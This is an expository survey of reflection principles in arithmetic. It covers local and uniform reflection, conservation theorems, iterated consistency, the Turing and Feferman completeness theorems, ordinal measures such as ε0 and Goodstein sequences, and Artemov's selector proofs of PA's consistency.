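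Because each restricted schema Rfn_Σn(T) is a listable set of bounded complexity, none yields the full local schema unless T + Rfn_Σn(T) is inconsistent. The theorem also implies that no consistent set of Σn sentences, for any fixed n, can axiomatise PA or a stronger theory in the same language, because adding uniform reflection to EA gives PA. Enayat and Visser (2023), in *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories*, credit this result to Michael Rabin, who proved it using nonstandard elements. They also show that every consistent extension of EA axiomatised by Σn sentences is incomplete, even if no machine can list its axioms. If such a theory were complete, Rosser's version of provability from the true Σn sentences would define truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) proves an analogue of the unboundedness theorem for arithmetic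 with variables for sets of numbers.

### When simple instances are enough

No restricted schema yields all of Rfn(T), but a restricted schema often suffices to prove a conclusion of limited complexity. A theory is *conservative* over a weaker one for a class Γ if the weaker theory already proves every sentence in Γ that the stronger one proves. Beklemishev showed that T + Rfn(T) is conservative over T + Rfn_Γ(T) for Γ whenever Γ is Σn or Πn+1 with n at least 1. For instance, if T + Rfn(T) proves a Σ3 sentence, then T can prove it using only the reflection axioms □φ → φ in which φ is Σ3.

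His proof went through the modal logic GL. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, found a direct one that uses only D2 in addition to D1, so the result also holds for nonstandard predicates that violate D3. The idea is clearest when the proof uses just one axiom. Suppose γ is in Γ and T proves (□φ → φ) → γ, where φ may be as complex as one likes. The following are then provable:

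1. □φ ∨ γ, because if ¬□φ, then □φ → φ holds and γ follows
2. φ → γ, because φ implies □φ → φ
3. □φ → □γ, from line 2 by D1 and D2
4. □γ ∨ γ, from lines 1 and 3
5. γ, from line 4 and the axiom □γ → γ

T proves the first four lines, and the fifth needs reflection only for γ, so the proof no longer uses the complex axiom for φ. If the original proof uses several axioms, the same method removes them all, but it also needs reflection for sentences such as □φ ∨ γ. These must belong to Γ, up to equivalence in T, so Γ has to include the Σ1 sentences.

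This explains why the theorem leaves out Π1, for which the result is false. Rfn(PA) proves the Π1 sentence that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, using the axiom for ¬Con(PA). Reflection restricted to Π1 is equivalent to Con(PA), which does not prove that sentence. However, Beklemishev showed that Rfn_Σ1(T) proves every Boolean combination of Σ1 sentences that Rfn(T) proves, and therefore every Π1 sentence that Rfn(T) proves. For example, if local reflection for PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, which is Π1, then the Σ1 reflection axioms are enough to prove it.

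Rosser predicates may violate D2, and conservation fails for some of them. For each class Σn or Πn, Kogure and Kurahashi constructed a Rosser predicate whose full local schema proves Con(T) while the schema restricted to that class does not. They also found a single Rosser predicate whose full schema proves, for every such class, some Π1 sentence that the restricted schema does not. If T is Σ1-sound, every Rosser predicate has some restricted schema that proves all the Σ1 sentences the full schema proves. If T is consistent but not Σ1-sound, some Rosser predicate has no such restricted schema.

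Uniform reflection also has a conservation theorem over local reflection. Added to EA, RFN_Σ1(T) proves no Σ2 sentence that Rfn_Σ1(T) does not. The additional sentences it proves are therefore not Σ2; they include sentences like the Worm principle, which is Π2. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives a new proof of the general form of this theorem. The proof uses a principle between the two, uniform reflection restricted to numbers defined by some formula of limited complexity. Replacing such a number's numeral with its definition turns a statement about the number into an ordinary sentence.

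### Choosing a form

The weakest sufficient form is usually the best choice, since it assumes the least about T. The restricted uniform forms also have a practical advantage, because each is a single sentence, whereas by the unboundedness theorem no finite set of arithmetical axioms can consistently replace a full schema.

| Purpose | Form to use |
|---|---|
| To trust T when it proves that a search never succeeds | Con(T) |
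| To trust T when it proves that a particular program halts on a particular input | Rfn_Σ1(T) |
| To trust T when it proves that a program halts on every input | RFN_Σ1(T) |
| To use theorems of T of any complexity, one specified sentence at a time | Rfn(T) |
| To pass from "T proves every instance of φ(x)" to ∀x φ(x) | RFN_Σn(T) if φ is Σn or Πn+1; RFN(T) to cover every formula |
| To reason about all theorems of T at once, whatever their complexity | Global reflection, with axioms for truth |
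| To turn a proof in T of □φ into a proof of φ without strengthening T | The rule "from □φ, infer φ", if T is Σ1-sound |

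## Measuring what reflection adds, once and repeatedly

The strength of a reflection principle is easiest to see over a weak theory. EA allows induction only for bounded formulas. Adding uniform reflection for EA gives induction for every formula, and the resulting theory proves exactly the theorems of PA.

### From reflection to induction

Take any formula φ(x), and suppose that φ(0) holds and that φ(x) always implies φ(Sx). Deriving φ(3) from these assumptions takes three steps: φ(0) gives φ(1), φ(1) gives φ(2), and φ(2) gives φ(3). Deriving φ(1000) takes a thousand steps of the same kind. EA has no single proof that covers every number, but it can describe the recipe for writing these proofs. It therefore proves

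∀n Prov_EA(⌜(φ(0) ∧ ∀x < ṅ (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → φ(ṅ)⌝)

Uniform reflection removes the provability predicate:

∀n ((φ(0) ∧ ∀x < n (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → φ(n))

If φ(0) holds and φ(x) implies φ(x+1) for every x, then the left side holds for every n, so φ(n) holds for every n. This is the induction axiom for φ.

Kreisel and Lévy, who noted this argument, also showed the converse, that PA proves every axiom of RFN(EA). Since the axioms of EA have low complexity, PA can convert an EA proof of φ(n) into one whose formulas stay below a fixed complexity. It can then use a partial truth predicate to show, by induction on the lines, that each line is true.

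The equivalence also holds level by level. For k ≥ 1, EA plus uniform reflection for Πk+2 formulas is equivalent to induction for Πk formulas, and so to IΣk. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2019) credits this exact version to Daniel Leivant. For example, IΣ1 is EA + RFN_Π3(EA). The indices differ by two because reflection applies to the whole implication above, not just to φ. If φ is Πk, the clause "φ(x) → φ(Sx) for every x below n" is equivalent to a Πk+1 formula. This clause is the antecedent, so the implication is Σk+1, and reflection for Σk+1 formulas is equivalent to reflection for Πk+2 formulas.

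In a language with a truth predicate, reflection is stronger than induction. Take EA with the axioms ∀x (Tr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) ↔ φ(x)) for each arithmetical formula φ. Adding induction for all formulas, including those that contain Tr, yields no arithmetical theorems beyond those of PA. Adding uniform reflection for all formulas yields more, including uniform reflection for PA, as Beklemishev and Pakhomov point out. For any particular φ and ψ, the original theory proves that φ ∧ ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. Reflection combines these separate theorems into one statement about all pairs of sentences, and does the same for the other connectives and the quantifiers.

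### Induction up to ε0

Uniform reflection for PA also yields induction, but along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. The positions in such orderings are ordinals. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 is the first one larger than every finite tower of ω's.

Every ordinal below ε0 can be written as a finite sum of powers of ω, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·3 + 5, with exponents that never increase from left to right and are written in the same way. PA can code these expressions as numbers and compute which of two ordinals is larger. The nested lists in Gentzen's consistency proof are another notation for the same ordinals: the list [a, b] stands for ω^a + ω^b, so [] is 0, [[]] is 1 and [[[]]] is ω.

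Call a formula φ progressive if it holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. Transfinite induction up to α states that a progressive formula holds of every ordinal below α. Up to ω, this is ordinary induction. Gentzen found a way to go from α to ω^α. Given φ, let φ′(α) be the formula

for every β, if φ holds of all ordinals below β, then φ holds of all ordinals below β + ω^α

If φ is progressive, so is φ′:

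1. φ′(0) holds because ω^0 = 1, and the only ordinal to add is β itself. Since φ holds below β and is progressive, it holds of β.
2. If φ′(α) holds, then k applications of it take us from β to β + ω^α·k. Every ordinal below β + ω^(α+1) lies below one of these, so φ′(α + 1) holds.
3. If α is a limit, such as ω, every ordinal below β + ω^α already lies below β + ω^δ for some δ smaller than α.

Transfinite induction for φ′ up to α therefore gives φ′(α). With β = 0, this means that φ holds of every ordinal below ω^α.

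Starting from ordinary induction, PA proves transfinite induction up to ω^ω, then up to ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Each step uses a formula with more quantifiers than the last, so this method never produces a single proof for all the towers. But for each formula φ, PA proves the statement "for every n, PA proves transfinite induction for φ up to a tower of n ω's." Uniform reflection then gives induction for φ up to every tower, and hence up to ε0. PA alone does not prove induction up to ε0, because Gentzen derived Con(PA) from it.

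Transfinite induction up to ε0 also yields uniform reflection for PA. *Slow Reflection* (Freund 2016) proves this one fragment at a time. Induction up to a sufficiently high tower gives reflection for IΣx, and the height needed grows with x. So PA + RFN(PA) has the same theorems as PA with transfinite induction up to ε0.

### Goodstein sequences

One consequence concerns only whole numbers. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 4 becomes 2^2. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Next, we write the result with powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 4, this gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, ...

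| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, even though the numbers seem to grow without end. Changing the base does not change the ordinal in the last column of the table, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so the number eventually reaches 0. The sequence from 4 reaches 0 when the base is 3·2^402,653,211 − 1, which has about 121 million digits.

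Goodstein's argument uses induction up to ε0, so PA + RFN(PA) proves that every Goodstein sequence ends. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this. PA does prove that the sequence ends for each particular starting number, since each such statement is a true Σ1 sentence. The general statement, like the Worm principle, is equivalent over PA to uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas.

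PA fails here because the sequences take too long. Logicians measure this with a list of functions indexed by ordinals. F₀(x) is x + 1, and Fα+1(x) is the result of starting from x and applying Fα a total of x + 1 times. So F₁(x) = 2x + 1, and F₂(2) = 23, because 2 goes to 5, then 11, then 23. F₃(2) is 3·2^402,653,211 − 1, which is the base at which the sequence from 4 ends. At a limit ordinal, x determines which earlier function is used, with larger inputs giving later functions. For each particular ordinal α below ε0, PA proves that Fα has a value for every input. It does not prove this for F_ε0, which eventually outgrows every function that PA proves to be always defined. Freund notes that PA with uniform reflection for Π2 formulas does prove that F_ε0 is always defined.

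### Adding consistency again and again

If T is sound, we can strengthen it by adding Con(T), and then strengthen the result in the same way:

- T₀ is T.
- Tα+1 is Tα + Con(Tα).
- At a limit such as ω, T_ω combines the axioms of all earlier stages.

By the second incompleteness theorem, T₁ proves something that T does not, T₂ proves something that T₁ does not, and so on. The process continues past T_ω. A machine can list the axioms of T_ω, so there is a sentence Con(T_ω), which T_{ω+1} adds as an axiom.

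By Goryachev's theorem, adding local reflection Rfn(T) to T gives a theory that proves the same Π1 sentences as T_ω, the union of the finite stages. For one direction, we show that T + Rfn(T) proves Con(Tₖ) for every k, extending the earlier argument that local reflection for PA proves the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Given Con(Tₖ), the reflection axiom for ¬Con(Tₖ) implies the consistency of T + Con(Tₖ), a theory equivalent to Tₖ₊₁. Starting from Con(T), this gives Con(T₁), Con(T₂), and so on.

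For the other direction, suppose T refutes a single reflection axiom □φ → φ. Then T proves both □φ and ¬φ. By D1 it also proves □¬φ, so by D2 it proves □(0=1), and T₁ is inconsistent. So if T₁ is consistent, T is consistent with any one axiom of Rfn(T). A longer version of the argument shows that if Tₙ is consistent, T is consistent with any n of the axioms.

Suppose T proves a Π1 sentence π from n reflection axioms. If π were false, T would prove ¬π by Σ1-completeness, so T would be inconsistent with those axioms. Con(Tₙ) rules this out, so Tₙ₊₁ proves π. For example, if PA with local reflection proves Goldbach's conjecture, then PA with finitely many iterated consistency statements also proves it.

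*Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* (Beklemishev, 1995) shows that α rounds of local reflection prove the same Π1 sentences as ω^α rounds of consistency. Goryachev's theorem is the case α = 1, and two rounds of local reflection match ω² rounds of consistency. The two counts first agree at ε0, the smallest ordinal for which ω^α = α.

A single round of consistency can also be divided into smaller ones. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced a "slow" consistency statement for PA. In the version Freund uses, it states that for every x, if F_ε0(x) has a value, then IΣx+1 is consistent. F_ε0(x) always has a value, but PA cannot prove this, so slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA). Freund proved that reaching Con(PA) takes exactly ε0 rounds of slow consistency. If the definition uses IΣx+2 instead of IΣx+1, ω rounds are enough. Paula Henk and Fedor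 Pakhomov independently proved the same results and also constructed a statement that reaches Con(PA) in two rounds.

### Turing's shortcut

Alan Turing studied such sequences in a 1939 paper based on his doctoral dissertation. He hoped to classify theorems by "depth", with deeper theorems first appearing at later stages. His main result showed that this would not work, because every true Π1 sentence has a proof at stage ω + 1 if one describes the stages suitably.

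Before stage ω, each theory adds a single sentence to the last, so there is little choice about how to describe it. But T_ω has infinitely many added axioms, and Con(T_ω) depends on the formula that lists them. Suppose π is a Π1 sentence stating that every number passes a certain test. The simplest form of the trick is to describe T_ω with a program that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂, … while testing the numbers 0, 1, 2, …. If a number fails the test, the program adds 0 = 1 to the list.

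1. If π is true, no number fails, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
2. T proves that if π is false, the program eventually lists 0 = 1.
3. T therefore proves that if the listed theory is consistent, π is true.
4. Stage ω + 1 adds the sentence that the listed theory is consistent, so it proves π.

Turing's rules did not allow inserting 0 = 1 by hand. Under such rules, one describes a limit stage with a program that prints descriptions of earlier stages. The argument still works, because the program can print descriptions of the ordinary finite stages as long as the tests succeed and, after a failure, print a description of stage ω + 1 itself. If a test failed, stage ω would therefore include its own consistency statement among its axioms and would be inconsistent.

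The proof of π at stage ω + 1 is very short, but it gives no reason to believe π. For example, the sentence "61y² + 1 is never a square when y is greater than 0" is false, but its program passes the first 226,153,979 tests, starting from y = 1, and lists only genuine axioms of T_ω during them. At the next number it adds 0 = 1. Checking whether a program of this kind really describes T_ω requires finding out whether π is true, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

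Turing saw this, and Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) quote his verdict in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. He wrote that the trick would prove it, but only by assuming its truth in the choice of description.

The theorem also applies to consistency statements for very late stages. These are Π1 sentences, so each true one has a proof at stage ω + 1 under some description. The stage at which a sentence first becomes provable therefore does not measure its depth. No single description works for all true Π1 sentences. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) points out that if one did, a consistent theory with listable axioms would prove every true Π1 sentence, which is impossible.

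### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would reach every true sentence of arithmetic, not only the Π1 ones. Feferman refuted this in 1962 with his theorem on repeated local reflection. The theorem implies that no stage proves the Worm principle, however one describes the stages.

Feferman then replaced local reflection with uniform reflection. Turing's conjecture is correct for this version, since every true arithmetical sentence has a proof at some stage, given a suitable description of the stages. Frittaion gives a new proof of Albert Dragalin's corresponding theorem for arithmetic without the law of excluded middle.

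Uniform reflection succeeds where local reflection fails because it can imitate the infinite rule for inferring ∀x φ(x) from all its instances. Kurt Schütte showed in 1956 how to build a proof tree with this rule for any true sentence. For example, the tree for ∀x ∃y (y = x + x) has one branch for each value of x. The branch for x = 3 goes through y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ends at y = 6 with the true equation 6 = 3 + 3. Every branch ends, but there is no limit to how long the branches can be. If the sentence were false, some branch would go on forever.

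Pakhomov and colleagues turn the tree into a sequence of theories. They order its points so that each comes after those on the branches leading out of it, and assign each one a stage. When a point has infinitely many branches, earlier stages prove the sentence for each branch, and uniform reflection combines these sentences into the one with "for every x". The last stage proves the original sentence. PA could have proved the sentence in this example directly, but the method does not depend on that.

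Their shortest proof uses ACA₀, a theory that adds sets of numbers to PA without adding any arithmetical theorems. For a true sentence φ, it has three steps:

1. Construct a computable ordering L for which ACA₀ proves that φ is true if and only if L is a well-ordering, meaning that L has no infinite descending sequence.
2. Show that PA with transfinite induction along L proves the same arithmetical sentences as ACA₀ with the axiom that L is a well-ordering. Both theories therefore prove φ.
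3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra stage at the end, proves transfinite induction along L.

The third step uses Löb's theorem in place of an induction along L, which PA may not be able to carry out. Let θ be the sentence "for every a in L, the stage at a proves transfinite induction up to every b before a". By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to prove □θ → θ. We argue in PA, assume □θ, and take any a in L and any b before a. By the assumption, PA proves that the stage at b proves transfinite induction up to every c before b. The stage at a includes reflection for the stage at b, so it proves that induction holds up to every such c. It therefore proves induction up to b, as θ requires. This shows that PA proves □θ → θ, and hence θ.

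Feferman's original proof used much more intricate self-reference and, according to Pakhomov and colleagues, gave a bound of ω^(ω^(ω+1)) on the number of stages. They found the exact bounds for computable orderings that PA can verify to be linear. Every true Π2n+1 sentence has a proof along some such ordering of type ω^n + 1, so ω + 1 is enough for Π3 sentences. The bound ω^n + 1 is the best possible, because some true Π2n sentence has no proof along any such ordering of type ω^n or less.

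Turing and Feferman used a stricter system of descriptions due to Stephen Kleene, in which a program can distinguish successor stages from limit stages. In this system, ω^(n+1) + 1 stages are enough to prove every true Π2n+1 sentence, and with n = 0 this is Turing's ω + 1. Every true sentence of arithmetic is provable before stage ω^ω, and no smaller bound works for all of them.

### Why this does not find truths

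A program could generate every possible description and list everything the resulting theories prove. But some descriptions are defective, like the one for "61y² + 1 is never a square", and their theories prove false sentences. Selecting the good descriptions requires knowing which orderings are well-orderings. For an ordering built from φ, that means knowing whether φ is true.

Feferman also considered choosing all the descriptions in advance. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that along some paths through Kleene's system, repeated uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

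The consistency and reflection statements themselves contribute little to the proofs of these theorems. Walsh observes that Turing's proof does not use the consistency statements for the finite stages to derive π. The information about π comes from the description of the stages.

### Measuring theories with a fixed notation

Turing suggested saving part of his classification by choosing one system of names for ordinals in advance and using only those. The standard names for ordinals below ε0 are an obvious choice. Later logicians, beginning with Ulf Schmerl, followed this suggestion, and it gives informative results for the usual theories.

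To measure a theory, one counts how many rounds of reflection over EA it can prove. Beklemishev (2023), in *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra*, gives these counts:

| Theory | Rounds of consistency | Rounds of uniform Σ1 reflection | Rounds of uniform Σ2 reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IΣ1 | ω^ω | ω | 1 |
| PA | ε0 | ε0 | ε0 |
| PA + the Paris–Harrington principle | ε0² | ε0·2 | ε0 |

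The Paris–Harrington principle, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is equivalent over PA to uniform Σ1 reflection for PA, as is the statement that all Goodstein sequences end. Applying Σ1 reflection to PA once raises the number of consistency rounds from ε0 to ε0². Adding only Con(PA) raises it to ε0·2, according to Walsh, whose counts start from a slightly stronger base theory than EA.

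The rows for IΣ1 and PA follow a rule discovered by Schmerl. *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model* (Beklemishev 2022) extends it to languages with truth predicates. The rule is that α rounds of reflection at one level prove the same theorems of the lower complexity as ω^α rounds at the level below. IΣ1 is one round of Σ2 reflection over EA, so it proves the same Π2 sentences as ω rounds of Σ1 reflection and the same Π1 sentences as ω^ω rounds of consistency. IΣ2 starts one level higher, so it matches ω^(ω^ω) rounds of consistency for Π1 sentences. PA is the union of the theories IΣn, and the limit of the corresponding towers of ω's is ε0. This explains why ε0 measures PA without a detailed study of PA's proofs.

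A theory's position in a fixed notation cannot decrease forever, since the ordinals are well-ordered. But some infinite sequences of consistent theories do decrease in strength at every step. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) studies sequences in which each theory proves a reflection principle for the next. The same structure arises when each agent in a chain trusts only a weaker successor.

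The measurements depend on choosing a "natural" notation, and nobody has a general definition of one. Kreisel showed how an unnatural choice can distort them, using an ordering of the natural numbers. Given a Π1 sentence π, the ordering keeps the numbers in their usual order as long as they pass the test for π, and reverses the order of all larger numbers after the first failure. If π is true, this is the usual order, of type ω. If π is false, the larger numbers form an infinite descending sequence. Transfinite induction along this ordering therefore proves π. With Con(T) as π, an ordering of type ω is enough to prove the consistency of any consistent theory T, however strong. Kreisel also found computable orderings with infinite descending sequences along which PA still proves transfinite induction for every arithmetical formula.

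In theories with variables for sets of numbers, reflecting on statements about all sets avoids some of this difficulty. In *Reducing ω-Model Reflection to Iterated Syntactic Reflection* (2021), Pakhomov and Walsh use arbitrary well-orderings instead of a fixed list of names for ordinals, and measure a theory by the well-orderings it can prove to be well-orderings. ACA₀ has measure ε₀, and α rounds of this stronger reflection raise it to ε_α, the αth solution of ω^x = x, counting from 0.

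For arithmetic, Beklemishev proposed taking the notation from reflection. A list such as 1 0 1 stands for the theory obtained from EA by applying Σ1 reflection, then consistency, then Σ1 reflection again. One list comes before another if the second theory proves the first consistent. Lists that give equivalent theories count as the same, and the resulting ordering has type ε0. The same lists appear in the Worm principle. Walsh finds the system well suited to measuring PA but doubts that existing results distinguish it from notations that give wrong answers.

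Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried another approach, admitting only orderings that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can compare. This restriction blocks Kreisel's trick because such machines are too simple for an arbitrary Π1 sentence to be encoded in the ordering. Beklemishev and Pakhomov concluded that this approach, too, fails to solve the problem.

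## What a theory can verify about its own proofs

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. This limit arises because the quantifier in "has a proof" also ranges over nonstandard elements in a nonstandard model. The limit does not apply to statements that name a particular proof, so PA can establish a good deal about its own proofs one at a time.

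### Trusting a proof in hand

For every number n and every sentence φ, PA proves

Prf_PA(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ

where n stands for its numeral. Logicians call this explicit reflection. If n codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If n does not code a proof of φ, PA establishes this by calculation, and the implication follows again. For example, 2^270 codes the one-line proof of "0=0". When φ is 0 = 0, PA proves the implication by proving φ. When φ is 0 = 1, PA calculates that the list coded by 2^270 does not end in "0=S0".

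*Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) recounts that Gödel noticed explicit reflection in a 1938 lecture. The lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Artemov and Strassen had found the principle independently.

The local reflection axiom □φ → φ is equivalent to the generalisation ∀y (Prf_PA(y, ⌜φ⌝) → φ). PA proves every instance of this generalisation, but it proves the generalisation only if it proves φ. PA also proves that every instance is provable in PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits this result to Feferman.

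Sometimes a proof shows only that another proof exists. Elena Nogina showed that if PA is Σ1-sound, then for every n and φ it also proves Prf_PA(n, ⌜□φ⌝) → φ. If n codes a proof of □φ, then □φ is true by Σ1-soundness, so PA proves φ. But PA cannot prove its own Σ1-soundness, and Gadsby shows that when φ is 0 = 1, PA does not prove that all these implications are provable.

### Every finite part is provably consistent

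In 1952 Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each of its finitely axiomatised parts. A theory with this property is called reflexive. Let F be a finite set of axioms of PA. The following argument for Con(F) goes through in PA:

1. Suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 from F. Convert it into a proof that uses no lemmas, so that its formulas are no more complex than the axioms in F.
2. Take a partial truth predicate Tr_n that covers formulas of this complexity.
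3. Each axiom in F satisfies Tr_n, because PA proves the axiom and also proves that it is equivalent to its own truth in the sense of Tr_n.
4. The rules of logic preserve Tr_n, so by induction every line of the converted proof satisfies it.
5. But 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n, so there is no such proof.

The conversion in step 1 is necessary because a proof from simple axioms can contain formulas of any complexity. Grobner's sketch of the argument omits this step and uses a truth predicate suited to each proof. That works for a given proof, but Con(F) concerns all proofs, and no formula of arithmetic can quantify over the infinitely many truth predicates.

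Write PA↾n for the theory with the first n axioms of PA. Every proof uses finitely many axioms, and PA can prove this, so it proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every n, PA↾n is consistent". PA also proves each instance of this general statement, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove the general statement itself. Such a proof would use finitely many axioms, so it would be a proof in PA↾m for some large m. PA↾m would then prove its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. The proofs of the separate instances avoid this because the proof for PA↾n can use axioms of PA that come after the first n.

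PA can also formalise Mostowski's theorem, and so prove "for every n, PA proves that PA↾n is consistent". The mathematician Mikhail Katz asked whether this already counts as a proof in PA of PA's consistency. Artemov answers that it does not, because getting from "PA proves that PA↾n is consistent" to "PA↾n is consistent" requires the unprovable principle □φ → φ. But he accepts a version that specifies the proofs explicitly.

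### A cheap proof of every instance

PA also proves a statement that sounds very close to its own consistency:

∀x Prov_PA(⌜¬Prf_PA(ẋ, ⌜0=1⌝)⌝)

This sentence expresses that for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. Grobner proves it by cases, and the argument works for any theory T containing EA.

- If x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T, a calculation confirms this, and T can prove the result of the calculation.
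- If x does code a proof of 0 = 1 in T, then T proves every sentence, including the false sentence that x does not code such a proof.

The argument allows the second case, so it also works when T is inconsistent. Let T be PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. The list containing only the line "0=S0" is then a proof of 0 = 1, and its code is 2^9450. T also proves that 2^9450 does not code a proof of 0 = 1. T can prove this by starting with the proof that 2^9450 codes and using the contradiction that follows.

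Gadsby shows exactly how much such statements are worth. Let F(x) be a formula for a test that a machine can carry out, such as "if x is an even number greater than 2, it is the sum of two primes". PA proves that these are equivalent:

- For every x, F(x) has a proof in PA.
- If PA is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x.

The first statement implies the second because consistency implies reflection for Π1 formulas, so if PA is consistent, every provable F(x) is true. The converse repeats the proof by cases. If F(x) holds, PA proves it by calculation. If F(x) fails for some x, then PA is inconsistent by the second statement, so it proves F(x) anyway.

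When F(x) is "x is not a proof of 0 = 1", the second statement becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA). Any theory proves that, so PA can prove the corresponding first statement.

### Selector proofs

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, nevertheless argues that PA can prove its own consistency, provided that one accepts a kind of proof that mathematicians already use. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, calls it a selector proof. For an infinite list of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂, …, it has two parts:

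- a selector, which is a computable function s that gives a proof of Fₙ in PA for each n
- a verifier, which is a single proof in PA that s(x) is a proof of Fₓ for every x

Complete induction states that if ψ holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then ψ holds of every number. The textbook proof applies ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of every number below x". This method gives a separate proof in PA for each formula ψ, and PA can verify that the method always works. No single sentence of PA states the principle for all ψ, yet mathematicians readily say that it is provable in arithmetic.

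Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. Given a selector proof and a number n, we can compute s(n), and PA proves that this particular number codes a proof of Fₙ. PA then proves Fₙ by explicit reflection. If PA proved only that every Fₓ has some proof, we would need the Σ1-soundness of PA to conclude that each one has a proof.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi raised the clearest example in 2021. Let PA_ω be PA with the axioms Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on added for every finite stage. Any proof D in PA_ω uses only the axioms of some finite stage, and the consistency of that stage is itself an axiom of PA_ω, so PA_ω proves that D does not end in 0 = 1. A simple function computes the stage and this proof from D, and PA proves that the function works for every D. This is a selector proof, in PA_ω, that PA_ω is consistent, although PA_ω does not prove Con(PA_ω).

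PA has no such axioms to call on, so Artemov's selector for PA uses truth predicates. Given a number d, it does the following:

1. Check whether d codes a proof in PA. If it does not, write out the calculation that shows this, and stop.
2. Find a number n such that every line of the proof is a Σn formula.
3. Go through the lines in order, writing a proof in PA that each one satisfies the truth predicate for Σn formulas. For an axiom, use the axiom itself and its equivalence to its own truth. For any other line, use the fact that the rules of logic preserve truth.
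4. Write out the proof in PA that 0 = 1 does not satisfy this truth predicate.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of the proof, so d does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

The selector's output s(d) is the code of everything it has written. Each step is mechanical, and PA proves

∀x Prf_PA(s(x), ⌜¬Prf_PA(ẋ, ⌜0=1⌝)⌝)

Mostowski had to simplify the proofs first so that one truth predicate would cover them all. Here the truth predicate can depend on the proof d, so the simplification is unnecessary. *The Provability of Consistency* calls the truth predicate an invariant of the proof, since it holds of every line but not of 0 = 1. Each proof has its own invariant. If PA could prove that a single formula was an invariant of all proofs, it would prove Con(PA).

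### Is this what Hilbert meant?

In November 2026 Artemov restated his case in *Provability of Consistency*. Hilbert's consistency claim was about finite lists of formulas, whose codes are ordinary numbers. In 1928 Hilbert described a general finitary statement as "a hypothetical judgment that comes to assert something when a numeral is given". Artemov therefore identifies the consistency of PA with the infinite list "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. This list is weaker than Con(PA), because PA proves each sentence on it. Artemov considers it a fallacy to infer that PA cannot prove the weaker claim because it cannot prove Con(PA).

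Hilbert also described a consistency proof as an operation that transforms any derivation into a special form, together with proofs that the operation always succeeds and that no derivation of this form ends in a contradiction. This closely resembles a selector proof. Artemov claims only that Hilbert worked as if consistency were a list, not that he explicitly defined it as one.

The historical reading is plausible, but other universal statements can also be stronger than the list of their instances. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA does not prove it, PA still proves each instance, so the conjecture is stronger than the list. Artemov would ask for a selector proof, not just a proof of each instance. If someone found a selector proof of Goldbach's conjecture, most mathematicians would consider the conjecture settled, because a counterexample would make PA inconsistent, since PA would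 prove that instance and also refute it by calculation. They would be relying on the consistency of PA, as Gadsby's equivalence predicts. That is a small assumption when the conclusion is about primes, but anyone who relied on it to conclude from a selector proof that PA is consistent would be assuming the conclusion.

Artemov's definition also admits the easy proof by cases, since a computable function, the selector, can write out whichever proof applies. In 2024 Artemov accepted this as a proof of the list but not as a proof of consistency, because if x did code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would produce only a "fake proof" that it did not. *Provability of Consistency* excludes such selectors by requiring a sound informal argument that explains why the given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. It answers the objection that this requirement is informal by arguing that the usual view also relies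 on an informal judgement to reject Rosser's provable "consistency" statement.

That reply is fair, but the filter is limited, because Artemov's own selector also works for theories that nobody should trust. His 2024 paper extends the method to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. The construction never assumes that the theory is consistent, so it applies to U, or PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency and also has a selector proof of its own consistency. It even applies to PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, since that theory proves that its false axiom is true.

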